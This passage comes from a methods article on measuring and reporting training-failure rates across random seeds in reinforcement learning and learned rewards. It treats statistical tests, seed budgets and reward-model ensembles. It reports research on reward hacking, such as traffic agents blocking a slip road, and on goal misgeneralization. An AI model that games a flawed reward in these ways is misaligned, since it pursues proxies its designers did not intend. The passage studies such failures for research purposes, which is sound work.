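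The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways for an agent to explore an environment. One of them collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage, the share of the environment explored. The median reflected the collapsed seeds because it was taken over the tasks' averages, which included every seed. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which shows typical performance without letting either extreme dominate. But an experimenter who wants to know how often training collapses needs the seeds that the interquartile mean discards.

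A worst-case average instead emphasizes the worst runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring risk across training runs by conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst share of runs. The last column of the table uses the worst fifth. This average is very sensitive to rare failures, and two of them lower it from 18 to 10.8. But it stays at 0 once failures fill the worst fifth, so an algorithm that fails on 6 seeds gets the same score as one that fails on 15.

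Chan and colleagues found that reliability often differed from typical performance. During training, two algorithms for simulated robots, SAC and TD3, had similar median returns, but SAC did better on every measure of reliability.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures. It describes variation between training runs by the interquartile range, which spans the 25th to 75th percentiles and so can miss a failure rate below 25 percent. It applies the worst-case average to repeated rollouts of a trained agent. This helps show how dependable that agent is, but a failure rate describes the training procedure that produced it.

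### The case for mean return

A failure count treats all failures alike, while mean return also reflects their severity. In Patterson and colleagues' Cliff World experiments, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode, which gave them a much lower return than being stuck in a corner. Most users would care about that difference, even though both outcomes are failures.

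On Lava, volume removal and the baseline may have failed equally often, but the baseline's failures would then have been much worse. Volume removal's return of 9.75 ± 9.39 fits two failures averaging −0.5 and three successes averaging 16.6, while the baseline's 8.70 ± 12.83 fits two failures averaging −5.4 and three successes averaging 18.1. Other combinations are possible, but at least one baseline run must have ended below zero unless one returned more than 28. That is unlikely, since no IMPEC run on this task can have returned more than 21.2. Negative rewards come from standing on lava, so at least one baseline agent probably failed to stay off it.

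The failure count also depends on the threshold. A cut-off of 10 is useless on Go to Door, where every run falls below it. On Fetch, where the averages lie between 9.93 and 11.52, it can make modest differences look large. If returns there were normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, 42 percent of baseline runs and 10 percent of IMPEC runs would fall below 10, although the means differ by less than 1 point. With a cut-off of 12, the shares would be 69 and 66 percent. The mean is the better summary when returns form a single cluster like this. *Let's Play Again* (2019) also describes the mean as appropriate for well-behaved score distributions, but misleading when scores form several clusters or contain outliers.

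Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, provides the best recent evidence against yes-or-no verdicts. He trained agents with memory on a grid-world task using 30 seeds, and counted the task as learned if the success rate was at least 75 percent at two consecutive checks. Replaying the same saved agents with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 seeds. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 percent of the variation between seeds in the verdict and 16 percent of the variation in the final success rate. Detecting a 10-point gap between two kinds of agent would take 93 pairs of seeds using the verdict and 11 using the final success rate.

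Much of this noise probably came from where the threshold was set. The agents ended with an average success rate of 84 percent and a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so many were close to the 75 percent threshold, and each check covered only 32 maps. Reveron-Fonseca notes that other thresholds would change the share of noise. Agents that return either 0 or 18 would rarely cross a threshold of 10 when re-evaluated. The objection therefore applies strongly to Fetch but much less to Empty.

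### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the final return of every run. For five seeds, this is five numbers per algorithm, and it would have made the reconstruction above unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish all their runs so that others can analyse them, and they released their own.

With more seeds, a plot can show the same information. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each possible value. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the failure rate at every threshold. If the curve is flat between 2 and 16, any threshold in that range gives the same count. If it is steep around the chosen threshold, as it probably would be on Fetch, a small change in the threshold would change the count substantially.

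The failure rate comes next, together with the criterion for failure. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a similar measure for 50 seeds. Besides mean returns, it estimates the probability that a new seed will reach a stage called Phase 2 in most evaluation episodes. This estimate specifies what counts as success and uses the seed as the unit of analysis.

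The report should also give the mean return of the successful runs and that of the failed runs. These restore the severity that a count leaves out. They also allow a reader to divide the difference between two algorithms' means into three parts:

$$M_A - M_B = (f_B - f_A)(\bar S - \bar F) + (1-\bar f)(S_A - S_B) + \bar f\,(F_A - F_B)$$

The subscripts stand for the two algorithms, and a bar marks the average of their values. The first part comes from how often the algorithms fail, the second from how well they do when they succeed, and the third from how badly they do when they fail. If one algorithm never fails, its $F$ is undefined, and using the other algorithm's $F$ in its place sets the third part to zero.

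On Empty, IMPEC's mean was 10.8 points higher than information gain's. With the reconstructed runs, the first part is about 10.9 and the second about −0.1, so nearly the whole advantage comes from fewer failures. On Lava, volume removal's mean was about 1 point higher than the baseline's. The first part is 0, the second is −0.9 and the third is 2.0, so the higher mean would come entirely from milder failures. A reader could not have learned this from the two means and the two failure rates alone.

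## How many seeds are needed, and which kind

A run either meets the criterion for failure or it doesn't, so failures across independent seeds behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of exactly $k$ failures in $n$ seeds is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} f^k (1-f)^{n-k}$$

This is the binomial distribution, and it applies however the returns are distributed. Methods for comparing mean returns require more assumptions, and experts disagree about which to use. Patterson and colleagues recommend defaulting to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, prefer Welch's t-test, which compares two means and allows for unequal spreads. In their data, a bootstrap test meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate had a rate of about 10 percent when samples were small.

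### What a few successful seeds can rule out

If an algorithm's failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in five seeds is $(1-f)^5$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $f$ is 0.45, so five seeds with no failures give a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate. An algorithm that fails 24 percent of the time, like the baseline in the IMPEC ablation, would show no failures in five seeds about a quarter of the time.

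| Seeds, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this if the true rate is 24% | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 44% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 6% | 60% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Patterson and colleagues give an example of the 5 percent case. They trained DQN agents on PuddleWorld, a navigation task, and about one run in 20 did very badly. One sample of ten runs happened to include none of these failures, and four of the confidence intervals they calculated from it were too optimistic to contain the true mean. Here, about 20 runs were enough to show the variation and about 30 to estimate the mean accurately, but a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure requires 59 runs.

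### Intervals for a failure rate

When some runs do fail, the usual textbook interval takes the observed share $\hat f$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For IMPEC's 2 failures in 25 seeds, this gives −3 to 19 percent, and a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by including every possible rate $f$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from $f$ itself. Its limits are

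$$\frac{\hat f + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

| Failures | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23.1% to 88.2% |
| 2 of 25 | 8% | 2.2% to 25.0% |
| 6 of 25 | 24% | 11.5% to 43.4% |
| 8 of 100 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 24 of 100 | 24% | 16.7% to 33.2% |

Pairwise information gain's results on Empty best fit three failures in five seeds, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 90 percent. With 25 seeds, the intervals for IMPEC and the baseline overlap between 11.5 and 25 percent. With 100 seeds and the same observed rates, they would have been clearly separate. Comparing two algorithms requires its own test, because overlapping intervals do not show that they are equally good.

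### Testing whether two counts differ

Comparisons based on few seeds can show statistically significant differences where none exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters (2017)* ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test across all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. Colas and colleagues got a p-value of 0.031 when they compared two sets of five runs of the same program.

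Fisher's exact test suits small counts because it does not rely on an approximation. IMPEC and the baseline had 8 failures between them in 50 runs. If the two algorithms were equally likely to fail, every way of distributing the 8 failures among the 50 runs would be equally likely. The chance that exactly $k$ of them fall among IMPEC's 25 runs is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{25}{k}\binom{25}{8-k}}{\binom{50}{8}}$$

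This probability is 0.002 for no failures, 0.022 for one and 0.099 for two. Adding the three gives the chance of a result at least this favourable to IMPEC, a one-sided p-value of 0.123. The two-sided value, which also counts equally large differences in the baseline's favour, is 0.247.

Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.082 without naming their test. Boschloo's exact test is a likely candidate. Fisher's test includes only outcomes with 8 failures in total, which makes it conservative when counts are small, while Boschloo's lets the total vary. Boschloo's p-value is the probability that two equally good algorithms would produce a Fisher p-value of 0.123 or less, calculated at the shared failure rate that makes this probability highest. Here that rate is about one third, and the probability is 0.082. For two algorithms with six failures each, Boschloo's test gives 0.557, which matches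 the reported value. This explains the 0.557 better than a test comparing returns would. Both Fisher's and Boschloo's tests are valid, and neither gives a p-value below 0.05.

With five seeds per algorithm, if one algorithm never fails, the other must fail at least four times for Fisher's one-sided p-value to fall below 0.05. Zero failures against four gives 0.024, while zero against three gives 0.083. The reconstructed results for IMPEC and pairwise information gain on Empty were zero against three, so even that difference is not significant under Fisher's test. It is significant under Boschloo's test, with a p-value of about 0.03, so an experimenter who chose the test after seeing the counts could get either result.

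### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on how large a difference the experimenter wants to detect, how often the test may give a false positive and how often it may miss a real difference. The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and experimenters commonly aim for 80 percent. For true failure rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ with average $\bar f$, the approximate number of seeds per algorithm is

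$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar f(1-\bar f)} + z_\beta\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)}\right)^2}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

For 80 percent power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. For a 5 percent false-positive rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 in a one-sided test and 1.96 in a two-sided test. With failure rates of 8 and 24 percent, the one-sided formula gives $(1.645 \times 0.518 + 0.842 \times 0.506)^2 / 0.16^2 = 63.9$, which rounds up to 64 seeds.

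| True failure rates | Seeds per algorithm, one-sided | Seeds per algorithm, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 16 | 20 |
| 8% and 24% | 64 | 82 |
| 8% and 16% | 203 | 258 |

Fisher's test needs more seeds because it is conservative. A standard correction raises the required number of seeds from 64 to about 76 and from 82 to about 94. With the ablation's 25 seeds, Fisher's one-sided test would detect a difference between true failure rates of 8 and 24 percent only about 3 times in 10, and with five seeds about 1 time in 100.

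At two and a half hours a run, 64 seeds for each of two algorithms would take 320 hours, or about 13 days on one graphics card. This is practical for a grid world but not for many larger systems. An experimenter who can run only 20 seeds per algorithm can still detect large differences, but a null result would be only weak evidence against small ones.

The calculation also requires a guess at the true rates, and a pilot study gives only a rough one. True rates of 12 and 20 percent would be compatible with the ablation's counts, but detecting that difference would take 259 seeds per algorithm instead of 64. Colas and colleagues describe the same problem for mean returns. In one of their examples, an experimenter who underestimates the spread after a five-run pilot plans for 7 runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot, and more runs in the main study than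 the calculation gives. For failure rates, it is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would matter in practice than around the difference seen in the pilot.

### Comparing several algorithms

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Chen and colleagues tested full IMPEC and three reduced versions against the same baseline. If none of the four were better than the baseline, four independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 19 percent of the time. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because the tests share a baseline, which tends to make their errors correlated.

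The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0125. If IMPEC failed on 2 of 25 seeds, the baseline would have to fail on at least 10 to reach that level under Fisher's test, instead of 8 without the correction. To detect the difference between 8 and 24 percent with the same power, the approximate formula gives 99 seeds per algorithm instead of 64. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

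With the same correction, none of the 18 p-values in the six-task comparison of mean returns would be significant. The threshold would be 0.0028, and the smallest p-value, for IMPEC on Lava-Position, is 0.01. An experimenter can avoid much of this correction by naming one main comparison in advance, such as full IMPEC against the baseline, and treating the others as exploratory.

### Data seeds, reward seeds and agent seeds

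A single seed often controls every random choice in an experiment. Varying it is enough to estimate how often the whole procedure fails, but not to identify which stage is responsible. To find that out, the experimenter can give each stage its own random number generator and seed.

| Seed | What it fixes | What varying it alone measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The rollouts, the pairs and any errors in the labels | How much the result depends on the data the designer happened to collect |
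| Reward training | The reward network's starting weights and the order of the data | How often one data set produces a confused reward |
| Agent training | The agent's starting weights and exploration | How reliably one learned reward trains an agent |

Which seeds to vary depends on who will use the result. A company that has already paid for its labels needs to know how often training on those labels goes wrong, so it should keep the data fixed and vary the reward seed. A researcher recommending an algorithm to others should also vary the data, because each of them will collect different rollouts. With an active method such as IMPEC, data collection and reward training are hard to separate completely, because the state of the reward network affects which questions the judge answers.

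If failure is defined by swapped-pair accuracy, the experimenter does not need to train an agent and can use the saved computing time to run many more reward seeds.

Training both algorithms on the same data can make a comparison more sensitive. Suppose IMPEC and the baseline each train on the same 25 collections of rollouts. Fisher's test no longer applies, because the two sets of runs are not independent. McNemar's exact test can be used instead, and it counts only the pairs of runs in which one algorithm failed and the other succeeded. If both of IMPEC's failures occurred on collections where the baseline also failed, four pairs would differ, all in IMPEC's favour, giving a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or 0.063. If the failures never coincided, eight pairs would differ, six of them in IMPEC's favour, and the p-value would be 0.145.

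*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed (2026)* uses a design that allows this kind of pairing. From one stage of the study onwards, each condition has ten runs, one for each of ten base models, and each reinforcement learning run uses the same seed as its base model. Readers can therefore compare two conditions model by model. But because each condition has only one run per base model, a bad result could come from either the base model or the reinforcement learning. Separating the two requires several reinforcement learning runs from the same base model.

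### Several agents for each learned reward

McKinney and colleagues give a good example of how to do this in preference-based reinforcement learning. They distinguish the sampler, the agent that trains alongside the reward function and supplies its rollouts, from relearners, which start from scratch after the reward is final. On HalfCheetah, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward, for a total of 50. The design is nested because each relearner trains on only one of the learned rewards. They repeated it with different limits on the number of environment steps the sampler could take during reward learning, keeping the number of comparisons fixed.

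With a larger budget, the samplers earned more true reward but the relearners earned less. A designer who evaluated only the agent trained alongside the reward would have chosen the larger budget and ended up with a reward function that was worse for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the data. In an example run with a budget of 8 million steps, the compared segments were concentrated at high true reward because the sampler had become good at the task. In a run with 1 million steps, they were spread more evenly from low to high reward. A reward network trained mostly on good behaviour may learn little about how to improve an untrained policy, which is where every relearner starts. This adds to the concern about data sets that contain few failures, such as those in Confusing Minigrid. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment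 did not vary coverage separately from the budget.

The effect also did not appear in a small grid world, where more sampler training moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance, but did not noticeably hurt the relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that reward learning there either works fully or fails completely, which would leave little room for gradual decline.

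In another grid world, they compared a single reward network with an ensemble that averaged five networks. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the data included little from the other room, and a single network sometimes wrongly assigned it very high rewards. With single networks, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With ensembles, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

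McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each relearner directly from the learned reward, without trial-and-error training, so poor policy training can't explain the failures. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, because one network's excessive reward counts for only a fifth of the total. It would help much less with a mistake that all five share, such as a reward for calm water learned from the same comparisons. The result comes from one simple task with 20 seeds, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work at larger scale.

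### Why 50 agents can amount to ten observations

If a learned reward is badly confused, all five agents trained on it will probably fail. The second agent's failure then tells the experimenter little that the first did not. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several members of each household, and they measure it by the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{D}$$

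Here $k$ is the number of learned rewards and $m$ is the number of agents per reward. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between rewards. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

With ten rewards and five agents per reward, the effective sample size is 50 if $\rho$ is 0, about 17 if it is 0.5, about 12 if it is 0.8 and 10 if it is 1. Adding agents per reward cannot raise it above $k/\rho$, where $k$ is the number of rewards. For the narrower question of how often reward learning produces a confused reward, the sample size is ten whatever the value of $\rho$, because the experiment contains only ten learned rewards.

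As an invented example, suppose two of the ten rewards are confused, and all ten of their agents fail while all the others succeed. Counting this as 10 failures in 50 independent runs gives a Wilson interval of 11 to 33 percent. The correct count is 2 failures in 10, which gives 6 to 51 percent. The same mistake can make a chance difference between two algorithms look significant. A simple remedy is to reduce each reward to one number, such as the share of its agents that failed, and compare those numbers.

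The design effect also helps decide how to spend a fixed budget. If learning a reward costs $c_r$ and training an agent costs $c_a$, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_a}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

agents per reward. When the two costs are equal and $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, the best number is one. Ten rewards with five agents each then cost as much as 30 rewards with one agent each, and the 30 would give a more precise estimate. If new rewards need expensive human labels and cost 16 times as much as an agent, the best number at $\rho = 0.5$ is four. An experimenter who wants to separate reward failures from agent-training failures needs at least two agents for some of the rewards, even if this makes the overall estimate less precise.

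### Retraining agents on repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested whether their own method suffers from the failures that McKinney and colleagues found. Their method starts with a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction from preferences. One such function, for traffic control, rewards high average speed, and agents learn to block the slip road so that other cars can't join the motorway.

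After the repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents from different seeds on the corrected rewards, and the agents performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. Longer training improved the results in the pandemic simulation and did no harm in traffic, but much longer training eventually made performance worse in the insulin simulation. They therefore advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used during the repair, though a retraining test that stopped at that point would not have revealed the decline.

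The contrast with HalfCheetah could have several causes. The repaired rewards started from a person's description of the task, while McKinney and colleagues learned theirs from scratch. The repair method also compares the current agent's rollouts with those of a reference policy, which may provide the coverage that the HalfCheetah data lacked. In further tests, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's coverage matters more than its skill.

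However, the retraining results are averages over three seeds. Even if all three agents succeeded in an environment, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 63 percent. The paper also doesn't report results for several new agents trained on each repaired reward, so readers can't tell how much of any variation comes from the reward and how much from the agent.

For the main comparison with other methods, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later increased the number of seeds from three to nine. Each seed is a separate execution with new starting weights, rollouts and preference labels, so the nine runs are independent. But they report the interquartile mean, which drops the two best and two worst runs and could therefore hide two failures in nine. They calculate its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which Colas and colleagues advise against for samples smaller than 20. They also report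 that their method beat every alternative in at least one round of feedback in three of the four environments. Checking every round makes such a result more likely to occur by chance.

### A protocol to fix in advance

Most of the problems above get worse when the experimenter makes decisions after seeing the results. The experimenter should write down and date the following choices before the main runs begin.

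1. State what the failure rate describes. Name the task, the strength of the spurious correlation, the number of comparisons and the seeds that will vary. If several agents will share a reward, say that the reward is the unit of analysis.
2. Choose the criterion for failure and its threshold. For reward confusion, this could be a swapped-pair accuracy below 0.4 on 100 pairs. For a return threshold, it could be half the return of a reference agent trained on the true reward.
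3. Finish tuning first, and do not count the tuning runs. Give every algorithm the same number of settings to try. Patterson and colleagues warn that researchers know their own algorithm best and tend to tune it more carefully than its competitors.
4. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the number of seeds from it. List the seeds. If a run crashes because of a hardware fault, repeat it with the same seed. If training itself diverges, count the run as a failure.
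5. Name the main comparison and the test, including whether it is one-sided or two-sided. Use Fisher's or Boschloo's test for independent runs and McNemar's for runs that share data. Specify the correction for any further comparisons.
6. Do not add seeds because a result is almost significant. Testing once halfway through and again at the end raises a false-positive rate of 5 percent to about 8 percent. An experimenter who wants the option of stopping early should set stricter thresholds for both tests in advance.

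In one possible plan for the Empty task, each run might draw new rollouts and train one reward and one agent, all from its own seeds. A run fails if the learned reward's accuracy is below 0.4 on 100 swapped pairs. The smallest difference of interest is between failure rates of 8 and 24 percent, so IMPEC and the baseline get 94 seeds each, and a two-sided Fisher's test at the 5 percent level compares their failure counts. The agents' returns are a secondary result. At two and a half hours a run, the plan would take about 470 hours on one graphics card. Leaving out the agents would reduce this time without changing the main test.

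## What studies with many seeds and larger models have found

In some of the largest studies of how seeds affect learned goals, the agents trained on the true reward rather than one learned from preferences. These studies show how far two runs of the same procedure can diverge, but they are not evidence about reward learning. A grid world takes so little compute that researchers can repeat the run hundreds of times.

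### A hundred agents that differ only in seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They built on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line. The agent saw a shrunken image of each maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent often had no visible red line to choose.

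They redrew the objects in pure colours, used only mazes of five by five cells, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. A training run then took about 40 minutes on a graphics card instead of 40 hours.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately. Competence was the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Preference was the share of 1,000 test levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. They estimated how often this happens by testing an agent in levels with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20 percent of levels, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

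The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several competent agents preferred neither. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became much less competent. An experimenter who tested only the red line would have concluded that the seed made little difference, so a failure rate depends on the test as well as the training.

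### Why the seeds disagreed

The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow line appears in both of those grids. The network can learn to find it through either, and training favors neither. An agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents chose the gem, and that agents relying on the green grid chose the green line. However, the yellow gem also appears in the green grid, so the agents relying on that grid probably responded to shape as well.

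They tested the explanation on 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds. An agent that prefers a green line to a red one probably relies on the green grid, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because yellow contains green. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

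Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black, which appears in only one colour channel. When these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no misgeneralization and could not explain the result. The choice of colour channel is therefore only part of the reason that seeds led to different goals. Each seed set the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

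### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave them choices between 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Its score on that choice came from 1,000 levels, so the standard error was at most 1.6 percentage points, and chance in the evaluation cannot plausibly explain the preference.

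If one seed in 512 behaves this way, an experiment with 25 seeds has about a 5 percent chance of including such an agent. A 95 percent chance would take about 1,530 seeds. The Wilson interval for 1 in 512 runs from 0.03 to 1.1 percent, but even this is too narrow, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 by sorting and clustering the results to look for unusual agents. A search across that many behaviours is likely to find something unique. The agent is good evidence that rare seeds can produce competent agents with unusual goals. To estimate how rare this particular preference is, an experimenter would have to choose the criterion before training a new set of agents.

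### Changing the training levels

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin in CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They recorded how often agents reached the end without the coin, separately from how often they died or got stuck. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as random placement became more common. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, already made a large difference.

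They also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin still missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin must have influenced them somewhat.

These rates are shares of episodes, not seeds, and Langosco and colleagues give no seed counts. Each run took roughly 30 hours on a graphics card, so running 100 seeds for a single share of random coins would have taken about 3,000 hours.

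Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how training selects its levels. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return that the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V$ is its expected return. A mouse that always runs to the top-left corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and up to 1 when it is elsewhere. Ordinary training does little to correct this when the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that picks the levels where regret is highest, which here are those with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of levels.

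In practice, an adversary has to find such levels and estimate the regret. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 percent of levels had the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary random sampling needed about 10 percent. When a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly, the most flexible adversary, which also edits levels, succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share of such levels tested, down to 0.001 percent.

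Without that program, the same adversary did worse than random sampling on a task in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. The adversary used the highest return seen so far as its estimate of the best possible return. When chests were scarce, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated regret and failed to select useful levels.

The main results are means over seeds with standard errors, so they do not show how many seeds learned the wrong goal near each threshold. The method also needs a reliable true reward in the rare levels. If a learned reward favours the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret under that reward, so regret will not lead the adversary to choose the levels that would expose the mistake.

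### Seeds that differ in competence

An agent can also fail without having learned another goal. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to reach any requested cell of an eight-by-eight grid and rewarded them only on arrival. Across 20 seeds with the same settings, the success rate averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. Dash tested every combination of start and goal, and the trained agents made no random choices, so this range comes entirely from training. Each run had only 500 training episodes, and longer training might have narrowed the range.

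In most of the failures, the agent got stuck in another cell or went in a loop. Dash found a quick way to predict these failures by counting the cells next to the goal from which the agent would step onto it. If there are none, the agent can never reach the goal. The rule flagged goals for which the count was half or fewer of the adjacent cells. Of the flagged goals, 92 percent had success rates below 25 percent, and the rule flagged 93 percent of all goals with success rates that low.

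Under the true reward, the best seed succeeded about two and a half times as often as the worst. The same range with learned rewards would therefore not by itself show that the learned rewards caused it.

### Reward models that agree until they choose

To study learned rewards themselves, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, making 25 reward models for each task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The third used labels for whether individual summaries were factually consistent with their sources. In every group of 25, the standard deviation of accuracy on data similar to the training data was at most 1.2 percentage points.

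The reward models diverged when choosing from new text. Each model picked the best of several candidate answers, and the other models scored its choice. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the choice lower than it did, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it much lower. The gap remained at 3 billion parameters. Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best, and disagreement was also frequent on the assistant task and at every model size.

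As a language model was trained to maximise one reward model's score, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original language model was small. Tests on existing text can therefore underestimate how much reward models will disagree about the text a language model produces after being trained on one of them.

Disagreement between models does not show which one is wrong, so it does not measure a failure rate. The 25 models share five pretraining seeds, so they provide only five independent observations of pretraining's effect.

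### What an ensemble can repair

Averaging five networks helped in McKinney and colleagues' small grid world. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five language reward models. On the Reddit task with the largest models, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3 percent of the time on average. That rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90 percent for one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model, used as the judge instead, found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

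The next table shows how different ways of combining scores handle a bad answer that deserves a score of 0. The scores are invented.

| Scores from the five members | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four methods limit the damage from one member's error, but none can detect an error that all five members share. Taking the minimum score looks safest in this table, but a good answer then gets a low score if even one member wrongly scores it low. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than the alternatives.

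The benefit of the ensemble therefore depends on how often its members fail. If each of the five members independently overrates the bad answer with probability $f$, the median is wrong when at least three of them do. This happens only about 9 percent of the time when $f$ is 24 percent, but 68 percent of the time when $f$ is 60 percent, which makes the ensemble less reliable than a single member. Real members are also not independent, because they learn from the same preferences.

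Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that their ensembles did not remove. In the assistant data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50 percent for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Counting lists in the labelled data would not have predicted this. On the Reddit task, training with the ensemble doubled the length of summaries, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter under every member, and the summaries left out numbers.

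Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away. Reinforcement learning can move a language model's answers to a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Training on ties

A more direct way to remove a shared error is to add data that contradict it, such as ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. They are like the pairs in the cup example where the cup ends in the same place but the lamp is lit in only one rollout. Christian Moya, Alex Semendinger, Guang Lin and Elliott Thornley proposed training on ties in a 2026 paper. Later that year, Moya, Matlia and colleagues studied which ties to use in *Selective Tie Learning*.

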